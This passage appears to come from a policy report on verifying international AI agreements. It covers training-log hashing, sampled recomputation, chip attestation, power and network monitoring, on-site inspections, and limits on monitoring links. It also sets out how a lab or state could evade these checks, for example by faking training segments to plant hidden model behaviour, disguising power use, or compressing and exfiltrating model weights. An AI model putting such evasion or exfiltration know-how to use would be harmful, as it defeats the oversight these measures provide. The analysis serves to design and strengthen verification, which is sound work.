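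Without recomputing anything, the inspectorate can compare hashes across the entire run to confirm that each stretch of training, or *segment*, starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the last ends at the model the lab tested. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SciCheck* that their system omits this step, so a cheat could log segments from one run and submit the model from another. The *OVIG* system (2026) avoids this problem by treating the run as a single ordered sequence of saved states, with each segment defined by two neighbouring states.

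### Recomputing a sample of the run

An intact log could still contain invented checkpoints. To check for these, the inspectorate picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the logged program on the logged data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspectorate tests a random sample of segments.

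If a share *s* of the segments is false and the inspectorate checks *k* of them, its chance of catching a false one is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. The exact chance is slightly higher because the inspectorate wouldn't check the same segment twice. The table gives exact chances for a run of 1,000 segments.

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
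|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 99% | 29 |
| 10 | About 40% | About 260 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| None, because the lab never logged the forbidden run | 0% | No number is enough |

Sampling would probably expose a lab that skipped much of its training, but it could easily miss one that tampered with a single segment to give the model a hidden behaviour. To find a run that the lab never logged, the inspectorate would need other evidence, such as the number of chips and how much power they used.

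The inspectorate must choose the segments after the lab has committed to them, or the lab could prepare those segments carefully and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues point out a less obvious version of this problem. If the two sides agree on 50 checks and the inspectorate announces its choices as the run proceeds, the lab will know after the 50th announcement that nobody will check the remaining segments. To prevent this, the inspectorate could wait until the end of the run to choose, or give each segment an independent chance of selection so that the lab can't predict future choices from past ones.

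If the audit happens only after the run ends, the lab has to store every checkpoint. Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes. At five terabytes each, 1,000 checkpoints would fill five petabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes auditing the later training of commercial models with fewer saved checkpoints, reconstructing the missing ones from their neighbours. This reduces storage but gives the auditor more to recompute.

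Nguyen and colleagues tested sampling on three types of small neural network. In some runs, a simulated cheater stopped training early and faked the rest of the record. When 10% of a run was false and the verifier checked 10 segments, between 31% and 49% of the false runs passed, depending on the type of network. The formula predicts at most 35%, and the excess came almost entirely from chance in which segments were drawn. When half of a run was false, no false runs passed.

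They also tried to spot the false runs from statistics that a developer reports during training, such as how fast the model's errors fall. The detectors did little better than chance, because the cheat had copied those statistics from real training. An inspectorate that relied on a lab's training dashboard would have the same weakness, however often it checked.

These results confirm that the sampling works as the formula predicts, but they provide little evidence about large models because the networks had at most about 500,000 weights. The verifier also trained a reference model, so the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training. No inspectorate could afford that for a frontier model. Re-running the sampled segments took less than two seconds and caught most of the cheating, so the reference model is probably the part to drop. However, the verifier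 also used it to decide how close a match had to be.

### The cost of checking

If a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and an inspectorate has 1,000 similar chips, checking 50 of the run's 1,000 segments would take the inspectorate 45 days, and checking 260 would take nearly eight months. Those 260 checks would add 26% to the cost of the run, and Shavit thinks that labs would accept an extra 1% much more easily than an extra 20%.

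Choi and colleagues looked for a test that takes less computation. They noticed that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't trained on. This effect peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. An inspectorate can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data the lab says it used just before. If the model does no better on this sample than on similar text outside the training data, the lab probably skipped the data or invented the checkpoint.

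The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. Testing 1% of the data in every segment revealed even small omissions, and would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. It could not reveal secret additions, because the inspectorate can't test a model on data it doesn't know about. When the researchers added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the weights moved unusually far between checkpoints, and re-running that segment exposed the difference. They warn that a cheat who added a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape detection. That is a serious gap for safety, because a lab might only want to hide a small amount of well-chosen data.

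Safety training may take less computing to check than the long first phase. If it used 2% of the computing in the example above, the inspectorate could repeat all of it in 18 days instead of checking a sample. But much of safety training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers and training rewards the better ones. The lab can't commit to these answers in advance because they don't exist until the run is under way, so neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues could extend their protection against invented histories to reinforcement learning. The lab could still log each batch of answers as the model writes it, which would let the inspectorate re-run the steps that followed.

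Safety tests take even less computing to check. The 1,000-question test in the earlier example took nearly three hours, so repeating a random 5% of it would take the same chips a little over eight minutes. The inspectorate could also supply the test's seed, which fixes the random choices in the model's answers, after the lab had logged the checkpoint's hash. The lab then could not run the official test five times and report the highest score.

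### Why two honest runs can differ

All of this assumes that the same computation gives the same result twice, but on AI chips it often doesn't. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds 0.4, and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

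Different chips split up long sums in different ways, and even the same chip may vary from day to day, which can slightly change the results. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can build up over a training run and produce different weights. An auditor therefore can't just compare hashes of the results, because a correct computation may produce a different hash.

The usual answer is to accept any result that is close enough, but this tolerance leaves room for cheating. For the image-recognition networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One false run passed because 35 of the 50 steps in the checked segment were genuine, and the error fell just within the limit.

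Several teams are trying to remove the differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers made every training operation reproducible to the last digit on several kinds of processor. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can re-run any step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. The core calculations ran several times slower than with standard software. A lab racing its rivals would probably reject that slowdown for a whole training run, but might accept it for safety training alone.

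Exactly repeatable results may come sooner for testing a model than for training one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for running a trained model. The method gave identical results on three generations of AI chip in every trial of the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. If that holds for complete models, an inspectorate could repeat a lab's safety test on different chips and expect the same answers word for word.

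### Recomputing secret data

Open-1B's developers did not need to keep their data, code and weights secret, but a commercial lab would not send its own to a foreign government. Shavit's solution is a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The lab loads its files there, and the cluster confirms that they match the logged hashes and re-runs the chosen segments. The inspectorate learns only whether the segments passed.

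Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things that still have to be built. The location of the computing cluster would also be contentious. If it were abroad, the lab would have to send its most valuable files out of the country. The inspectorate would have to send people to examine and guard a cluster near the lab, so recomputation would no longer be fully remote, although a single visit might serve for many training runs.

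Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the work done outside the lab. The inspectorate asks the lab to repeat one segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. If the lab saves a checkpoint every ten steps of a 1,000-step segment, the inspectorate can pick one ten-step stretch and re-run only that. It could do this on a small trusted cluster, but it would still need some of the lab's data and a full copy of the weights.

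### Asking the chip

Instead of repeating the work, an inspectorate could ask the chips what they ran. *Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. It typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and signs the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes the software that it loads.
3. The inspectorate sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so that the host can't replay an old statement.
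4. The chip signs the number together with the software's hash.
5. The inspectorate checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The approved software could then write to the log directly, so entries would no longer depend on the lab's administrators. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's built-in software pauses at random moments and hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory. His example assumes one such snapshot per chip every ten days, or about 1,000 a day across 10,000 chips. The lab would have to produce a training transcript to explain each snapshot that inspectors examined. Attestation should also take far less computation than rerunning the training, since the chips do the work only once.

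Attestation requires the inspectorate to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and to believe that nobody has opened the chip since it was made. Shavit reports that hardware experts generally believe someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and the lab has that access. Most such attacks damage the chip, so an inspector who examined it afterwards would probably notice. Attestation therefore works best alongside occasional visits.

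The choice of supplier is a political problem too. A Chinese inspectorate might suspect that an American designer had built in a secret way for American labs to turn off logging, and an American one might suspect the same of Chinese chips. Shavit recommends open designs for the chip's security components, which each side's experts could study. Baker and colleagues add that someone would have to scan finished chips to check that they match the published design, which is still a research problem. Many existing chips might need replacing.

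### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its secret inputs. A lab could publish the hash of its weights and prove that the model with that hash gave certain answers to a safety test. The inspectorate could check this without seeing the weights or trusting the lab's chips, its staff or any manufacturer. It would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, which it could write itself.

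The obstacle is the computing needed to produce the proof. In 2023 Shavit judged that cryptographic methods of this kind were very inefficient and could not yet handle cutting-edge training runs. A few months later, Choi and colleagues called a related approach impractically slow. The methods may have improved since, but they needed to become much faster. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the same chips.

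Starting with small computations would be more realistic. The lab might prove that it obtained the released file by compressing the tested checkpoint, or that a small random sample of test answers came from the logged model. Either proof would verify a link that otherwise depends on the host's own software, but it would not show that the lab had logged the right model.

### Unaltered, true and complete

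Neither a signature nor a log guarantees that a statement is true. If a lab logs a refusal rate of 98% when the real rate was 60%, the log will preserve the false figure. Crosby and Wallach accept that their design can't prevent someone from entering bad data, though it can prevent anyone from hiding it later.

Recomputation checks whether the entry is true. If the inspectorate repeats part of the test on the logged checkpoint and gets 98%, it has good evidence for the score.

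Completeness is harder to show. A consistency proof guarantees that no entry has disappeared, but it cannot detect activity that the lab never logged. If the agreement required an entry for every chip-hour, gaps would be visible, but exposing a secret training run that the lab had logged as maintenance would still require recomputation, attestation or measurements at the site.

The log can't preserve the files behind the hashes either. OpenAI erased an early message board while repairing its systems. A log with roots held abroad could have shown that the board existed and when, but not what the agents wrote on it. The agreement would have to treat a missing file as a failed check, because otherwise a lab could avoid scrutiny by losing the evidence.

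A log does force a dishonest lab to commit to a false entry before it knows which segments the inspectorate will pick. Shavit notes that inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. If the lab has to keep the files, inspectors can later test the entry with methods that nobody has invented yet. If an employee leaks a checkpoint, the inspectorate can hash it and search the log for a match. A powerful model with no entry would be strong evidence of a hidden training run.

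## What would live feeds add, and which checks would still need someone at the data centre?

A tamper-evident log can't reveal work the lab never entered. But hidden work still occupies chips, uses electricity and, if it is large, moves a lot of data between machines. An inspectorate could put its own devices in the data centre to measure some of this, and receive the readings abroad.

### What a camera can show

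Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors install their own cameras in data centres and point them at the chips, mainly to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. A data hall is fairly easy to film because its tall cabinets, called racks, stand in rows and rarely move. If the cameras signed their images, as the IAEA's do, they could help establish that a rack stayed in place all month and that nobody opened its sealed door. They could also show someone plugging in an extra network cable, which would matter if the agreement limited how the lab may connect its chips.

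A camera can't show what the chips are computing. It also films only the outside of a server, which might be empty or contain different chips from the ones on the label. Comparing the video with power meter readings would help, because an empty server draws no electricity, but a host could put a heater inside.

Forged inspections are already a concern in export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare the serial numbers in a data centre with those reported to the US government. As an example of how someone might forge an inspection, it cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. It therefore advises inspectors to probe the equipment to check that it works and to examine labels for tampering, neither of which is easy to do by video.

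Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement to stronger methods. They think a capable host could evade cameras used alone, though doing so might expose it to other checks.

### What power draw can reveal

An AI chip uses much more electricity when working hard than when idle, so a meter on each rack could show whether chips the lab declared idle really were. Detailed readings might also indicate the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When a model is answering customers, power use depends more on how many people are asking questions.

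Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise its training. The state could, for instance, make training 20% slower so that it looked like ordinary use, and might readily accept the delay. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are doing an approved job and to record the pattern of power use. After that, the inspectorate would monitor only the power use and check that it stays close to the recorded pattern. A lab that often changed its models or software would need new recordings, so the inspector might have to return regularly.

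Baker and colleagues would use sensors for *compute accounting*, which means checking whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips did. Chip-hours are easy to count, but it is harder to tell how much computing happened in each one, because a chip may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and the quality of the software.

For example, a lab might report that a job took 100,000 chip-hours at 40% of the theoretical speed. If the inspectorate thinks good engineers could have reached 50%, the job should have taken only 80,000 chip-hours, which leaves 20,000 unexplained. The lab may have used them for something else, or its code may be slow. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest labs reach the expected efficiency. The inspectorate could also run the declared job on similar chips that it trusts and compare the two power patterns,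 although the host might be able to do the job faster while imitating the pattern.

Power is also an imprecise measure of computing. Power use varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In a hall of 10,000 chips, an error of 2% is equivalent to 200 chips running full-time. That is too few to train a very large model in a reasonable time, but plenty for a lab to run a safety test repeatedly and hide the bad results. Power meters are therefore much better suited to detecting a huge secret training run than to checking whether a lab tested its model honestly.

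A host might also bypass the meters with a hidden cable or a backup generator, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to look for both. Placing a sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but could require changes to the server design.

### What network traffic can reveal

A *network tap* is a device that copies data as it passes between machines. Chips training a large model constantly exchange data, so a tap could reveal far more about the work than a power meter could, including parts of the programs the chips are running. Baker and colleagues propose that taps record a random sample of this traffic and that a computer both sides trust compare it with the lab's declaration.

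A tap between individual chips could capture almost everything, but those links carry terabytes of data a second and often use proprietary technology, which someone would have to modify or replace. Tapping the slower links between servers, which carry around 100 gigabytes a second, is easier but misses whatever happens inside each server. Even that traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the lab encrypts the traffic, it also has to share the key with the computer that does the analysis.

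The main analytical problem was to establish from the captured traffic that the machines ran only the declared program, and nobody had solved it when Baker and colleagues wrote. A tap may eventually be the most informative device outside the chips, but an inspectorate couldn't rely on it yet.

Limiting the traffic may be easier than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into small groups, or pods, of perhaps 128. Chips in the same pod can communicate at full speed, but the pod has only a slow outside connection. A model running on the pod can still answer questions in text, because text takes up very little data. Pods can't easily train a large model together, because they would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights over the slow connections.

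An update to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which is too slow for a training run that involves many thousands of updates. Inspectors could enforce a speed limit like this with networking equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing the lab's code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if governments need to verify an agreement soon.

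But researchers are finding ways to compress the updates and send them less often, so a limit that works today might not work in a few years. A strict limit could also prevent permitted work with images and video. A single pod can probably test a model, or retrain it slightly, on its own. The limit could provide good evidence that the lab was not training a giant model across the whole hall, but it wouldn't show whether the lab tested the model it released.

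### Signals from the chips themselves

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its software, could reveal the most about a workload if the chip were secure. Two other signals reveal much less, but an inspectorate could collect them from abroad.

Servers in known places could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 km of the server. The host can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's private key and using it to sign replies from somewhere closer to the server. The check would show roughly which country the chip was in, but not which building.

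The other signal shows the auditor whether a chip is busy, but nothing about the work it is doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be taking part in an undeclared training run. The test seems most useful for chips that the lab says are idle, because a chip busy with permitted work could also miss the deadline.

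### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these devices with other methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle verify an entire agreement, so the others could still verify it if a host defeated one of them. The three technical layers would generally need people at the data centre to install or inspect equipment, while the other three could operate mostly elsewhere.

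| Layer | How it works | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a signed record of what they run | Inspect random chips for tampering, unless the chips are tamper-proof |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Install the taps and inspect their enclosures |
| Power and other physical sensors | Trusted computers repeat some of the declared work and check that all the chips' work adds up | Install the sensors, inspect them and look for hidden power supplies |
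| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations confidentially | Meet employees in person at a secure office |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Conduct the interviews where the host can't listen |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence by their own means | Recruit and meet sources, where agencies rely on them |

Whichever layers it uses, an inspectorate has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else significant, and that there are no hidden ones. A sensible cheat would fake whichever of these was easiest. For example, even excellent power meters at a known site are little use if the host can run the forbidden job in a building without meters.

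The sensors in this scheme may not provide a live feed. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring devices could often stay disconnected from the internet, so that nobody could use them to steal data or sabotage the data centre. Inspectors would read the logs on site, with the owner's staff watching, so the readings might arrive weeks late. A compromise would be to analyse the readings inside the data centre and send abroad only a short result, such as "no unexplained work today". The inspectorate would get prompt warnings but would still have to visit to examine the underlying data.

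The whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with fairly little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. The UK's AI Security Institute did run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, using chips' security features to run confidential safety tests. That is encouraging, but a pilot with a willing company doesn't test whether the chips could resist a hostile government.

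### Visits to random racks

To make visits less intrusive, Belfield suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitors. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI lab might more readily accept inspectors who open 30 racks and leave than inspectors who can wander through the building.

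The sampling works well against large violations. If a hall has 1,000 racks and the host has tampered with the monitors on 100 of them to hide a training run, inspectors who check 30 racks at random have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the host tampered with only one rack, which might be enough for a secret safety test, the chance falls to 3%.

These figures assume that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems, recommends examining critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. A lab would use these techniques to protect itself, but inspectors could use them too if they were at the data centre rather than watching through a phone camera.

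The inspectors should also choose the racks after they arrive, because a host who had the list in advance could repair those racks first. Checking racks also won't reveal a room that is missing from the floor plan. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's design checks, including during construction, when a room is harder to hide.

### Why some proposals start with visits and others with remote tools

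Belfield would begin with remote monitoring and add trial inspections of data centres later, perhaps as a distant goal. Scher and Thiergart would rely on inspections first because most of the remote tools aren't ready. They disagree partly about how much a chip could eventually do by itself.

The case for remote tools is that a sufficiently secure chip would make an inspector unnecessary. Such a chip might run only approved work, or need a licence that a regulator abroad renews every few weeks. If nobody could open the chip without destroying it, an inspector at the rack would learn very little more. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong versions of these features might let a regulator govern chips without knowing where they are. Zero-knowledge proofs could go further, if they ever became fast enough for large training runs.

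In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart published rough estimates of how long various methods would take to prepare. They rated all of the following as highly feasible:

- A registry of chips, and physical counts to check it: less than a year.
- Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre: less than two years.
- Location checks that time a chip's replies: two to four years.
- Tamper-evident chips: one to five years.

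They also discuss fitting a secure processor beside an existing AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-proof box. The processor might take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and install. Someone would have to visit each data centre to install it, even though it is a tool for remote monitoring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a scale of audit quality whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The researchers who devised the scale said this level was not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An inspectorate could send people to count chips fairly soon, but a system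 that could reliably catch a deceptive state would take longer.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions:

- **Who might cheat.** Belfield expects that an international AI agency would probably consist of US allies, without China. Scher and Thiergart assume a rival state that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks and has the chips in its own buildings. Remote monitors with occasional spot checks might be enough for an ally.
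- **How secure chips can become.** The record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Intel also reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and a rival's security technologies. Chips designed mainly for security might do better.
- **When the agreement starts.** A treaty signed next year would have to work with chips that already exist. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
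- **Which kind of access governments will accept.** Belfield treats visits as politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are worried enough about AI to allow them.

If the host is a rival state, the argument for visits looks stronger than the argument for remote tools for the next few years. The longer periods that Scher and Thiergart estimated have not yet passed, and even chips with good security features would need random inspections unless they were tamper-proof. The argument for remote tools is mostly that they might replace some of those visits later.

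### Computing that nobody declared

A live feed from a known data centre can't show that there are no others. Scher and Thiergart point out that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and that probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Satellite images can reveal construction and cooling equipment but are unlikely to show which kind of chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. It would be much less reliable for smaller sites, which could be used together for one training run.

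Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to track the chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave and follow them to their data centres. They would then check random samples of the chips until they are destroyed. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to track, because governments would have to find them first.

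Belfield argues that inspectors wouldn't need to audit every chip, because a large training run uses so many of them. A random check could still easily miss a small diversion. Remote location checks could help a great deal, because the inspectorate could query every chip that supports them instead of visiting a sample.

People can also reveal a secret site. Baker and colleagues give the example of a host that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. The host might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's employees could talk. But once a tip or satellite image identifies a suspicious warehouse, someone usually has to go inside to find out what it contains. If the host refuses, the inspectorate is in the same position as the IAEA in Iran.

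### What inspectors would still have to do

The table below shows which duties remote methods could take over if the host might try to deceive the inspectorate. If the inspectorate trusted the host, several answers would be more favourable to remote methods.

| Duty | Can remote methods replace it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching doors and sealed racks | Yes, once devices are in place | Cameras and electronic seals can watch day and night |
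| Installing devices | No | Someone the inspectorate trusts has to connect the right meter to the right rack |
| Counting chips | Partly | Cameras and location checks can show that chips stayed put, but the first count has to establish that they are real |
| Checking enclosures | Partly | Sensors can report some break-ins, but a carefully repaired hole may need close examination |
| Reading meters and logs | Partly | The data could go abroad, but the host may insist that inspectors read it on site |
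| Interviewing staff privately | No | On a video call, the host may be listening or sitting beside the employee |
| Arriving unannounced | Partly | Random electronic checks can surprise the host, but can't open a door that no camera covers |
| Looking for undeclared sites | Partly | Satellites, chip records and intelligence can identify a suspicious site, but confirming what is inside usually requires a visit |

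Private interviews can take place away from the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that the lab regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectorate secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the host couldn't identify a whistleblower by a long meeting. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large project gives the inspectorate many people to interview. The number of people involved may fall as AI systems do more of the research.

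The employer could send only loyal staff, or impostors, to the interviews. The inspectorate could compare the names with published papers and check whether each person knew what someone in that job should know. A small, carefully chosen team might still keep a secret, so interviews are a useful supplement to technical evidence but a weak substitute for it.

### Residents and visitors

Remote tools are much better at replacing a resident inspector than an occasional visiting one. Watching one door around the clock takes about five full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. A pair of cameras and a few seals can do most of this more cheaply. Scher and Thiergart cite START, the US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, as a precedent for continuous monitoring at the gates of sensitive sites.

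Inspectors would visit mainly to check that the cameras, meters and seals can still be trusted, since those devices can't fully check themselves. Installing more of them would probably make each visit longer. A team might come four times a year to open a random selection of racks and repair equipment. Because the team wouldn't live on site, it could include hardware security specialists who wouldn't agree to move near a remote data centre.

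Residents have some advantages over cameras. They might notice that a supposedly empty hall has become noisy, or that a familiar engineer has stopped coming to work. They could also reach a failed meter within an hour, which matters when a safety test takes only three hours. But the host would get to know them and could learn their routines, and after a few years the residents might become reluctant to accuse people they see every day.

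A small office in the same city as the lab might provide most of these benefits. Its staff could hold the private interviews and respond quickly to faults, while cameras watched the racks and visiting specialists checked the cameras. Such offices proved valuable to the IAEA when the pandemic made travel difficult. Rotating the staff every year or two would make them less likely to become too close to the host, though each replacement would need a visa from the host's government.

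## What secrets could a monitoring link expose?

A host that intends to keep an agreement may still object to the cameras, meters and accounts that would prove its compliance, because they could also reveal its secrets to a rival. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically insisted that verification must not leak security-sensitive information or, to a lesser extent, their companies' trade secrets. A host that intends to cheat can raise the same objection, so inspectors have to be able to tell which fears are reasonable.

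### What the host stands to lose

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model outside the lab's control without paying to train it. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic warned that someone who stole its weights could bypass its monitoring and safeguards. A leak would therefore undermine the safety agreement as well as hurt the lab.

Training methods take up much less space than model weights. The choice of data, the order of the training rounds and a few dozen settings might fit in several pages, and a read-only account could display most of them. Power readings reveal less, but a rival that saw a data hall's power use climb in March and fall in June could guess that the lab had just finished a large training run.

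System records can also help hackers, since job logs may contain software versions, machine names and staff accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into the monitoring equipment, such as a network tap or sensor. An inspectorate that collected records from several labs would itself become an attractive target.

Baker and colleagues consider the location of data centres less sensitive than what labs do inside them, although an enemy could use a list of sites to choose military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The condition of a site, such as which transformer has no spare, may be more useful to an attacker than its address, because satellites can often find a large building but can't show that kind of detail.

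### How a link compares with a visitor

A host can search visiting inspectors, take their phones and have staff escort them everywhere, as hosts have done for decades under nuclear arms control agreements. The search matters because a small storage device can hold a lot of data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which proposes restricting how much data leaves a data centre, notes that someone could get around the restriction by walking in and carrying the model's weights out on a thumb drive.

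During an on-site visit, the host can't check what an inspector remembers. An expert who glimpses a screen can't memorise trillions of weights, but might remember that the lab trains on an unusual kind of data, which could save a rival months of work. With a monitoring link, the host can keep a copy of everything that leaves, so it knows what it has revealed. But the recipient can keep a copy too, and study it for years with more experts than an inspection team could bring.

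Encryption can remove the advantage the host gains from reading the device's messages. The IAEA's cameras encrypt their images, possibly so that even the host can't read them. But a lab would be very unlikely to accept a device in its data hall that sent out messages the lab couldn't read. The device could instead sign each message and show it to the host, which would check that the message contained only the agreed readings before it was encrypted and sent. Because the host would see the readings, it should make its declaration first, as at the IAEA.

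### How long would the weights take to leave?

A host can protect its model weights by limiting how much data the link can carry. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

For a rough estimate, we need the size of the weights, which leading labs rarely publish. A comment on *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests 1 to 10 TB. Suppose a model has 3 trillion weights of two bytes each, or 6 TB. Suppose also that a thief already has access to the weights, controls everything the link sends, and can use its full capacity unnoticed.

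A link that carries 10 kilobytes a second is fast enough for meter readings, seal reports and hashes, but it would take about 19 years to transfer 6 terabytes (6,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 600 million seconds).

The thief could compress the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of 16 with little loss of ability. The thief would have to train the stolen copy to repair it, but far less than the original developer did. Brown and colleagues think larger models might shrink by a factor of 100 or more. For the largest model they examined, however, they showed only that the compressed weights stayed close to the originals, not that a restored model works well.

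| Link | Rate | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast office connection | 125 MB a second | 13 hours | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| One video stream | 250 kB a second | 9 months | 17 days | 3 days |
| Meter readings, seal reports and hashes | 10 kB a second | 19 years | 14 months | 10 weeks |
| One short daily report | 1 kB a day | 16 million years | 1 million years | 160,000 years |

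Copying the weights over a slow link would take weeks, so such a link protects them fairly well, especially if the host can spot a transfer that long. A video feed is riskier because a thief might hide data in the images.

A monitoring link can also be much slower than the connections a lab needs for its business. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, whereas a link of 10 kB a second carries less than a thousandth of that. A rival that had broken into the lab would probably prefer to use the business connections. This could change if labs closed those connections, which would make a monitoring link a conspicuous exception. Anthropic described preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, and said it might eventually have to move them to networks with no outside connection.

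Limits on data volume do almost nothing to protect training methods, because a one-megabyte file of code could leave through the same 10 kB-per-second link in under two minutes.

They also deprive the inspectorate of most of its raw evidence. If the 1,196 transcripts that METR studied after the Hugging Face attack averaged two million tokens each, they would come to about 10 GB and take 11 days to send. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size, which would cut the wait to around a day. But their method requires the computers at both ends to produce identical results, and different chips often produce different ones.

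### One-way links and delays

A one-way link, also called a data diode, typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back. If the link points out of the lab, nobody abroad can use it to send commands to the lab's machines. This protects well against sabotage, but the outgoing data can still contain secrets.

The drawback of a one-way link is that the inspectorate can't send requests. It can't open a folder or have a lost reading sent again, so a read-only account wouldn't work. It also can't send a chip the fresh random number that proves an attestation is new. The two sides could agree to have the lab's staff type in short requests by hand, but this would warn the host of each check.

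Delaying the release of data protects secrets that go out of date, such as which hall is under repair or when the lab plans to launch a model. A month's delay does little to protect a training method that stays valuable for a year, and it could let the lab launch a model before the inspectorate has read the test records.

Sending an encrypted copy abroad immediately and releasing the key later would keep the records safe in the meantime, but the inspectorate would still find out late.

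### Rooms and devices that both sides control

The most sensitive records could stay in a review room on the host's premises. Inspectors would read complete files there on computers with no outside connection, and the host would check their notes before they left.

Baker and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement for computers that test a lab's models and data. The inspectorate supplies and guards the computers. The host controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Bribery might defeat these precautions, but the lab already faces that risk in its own data centres.

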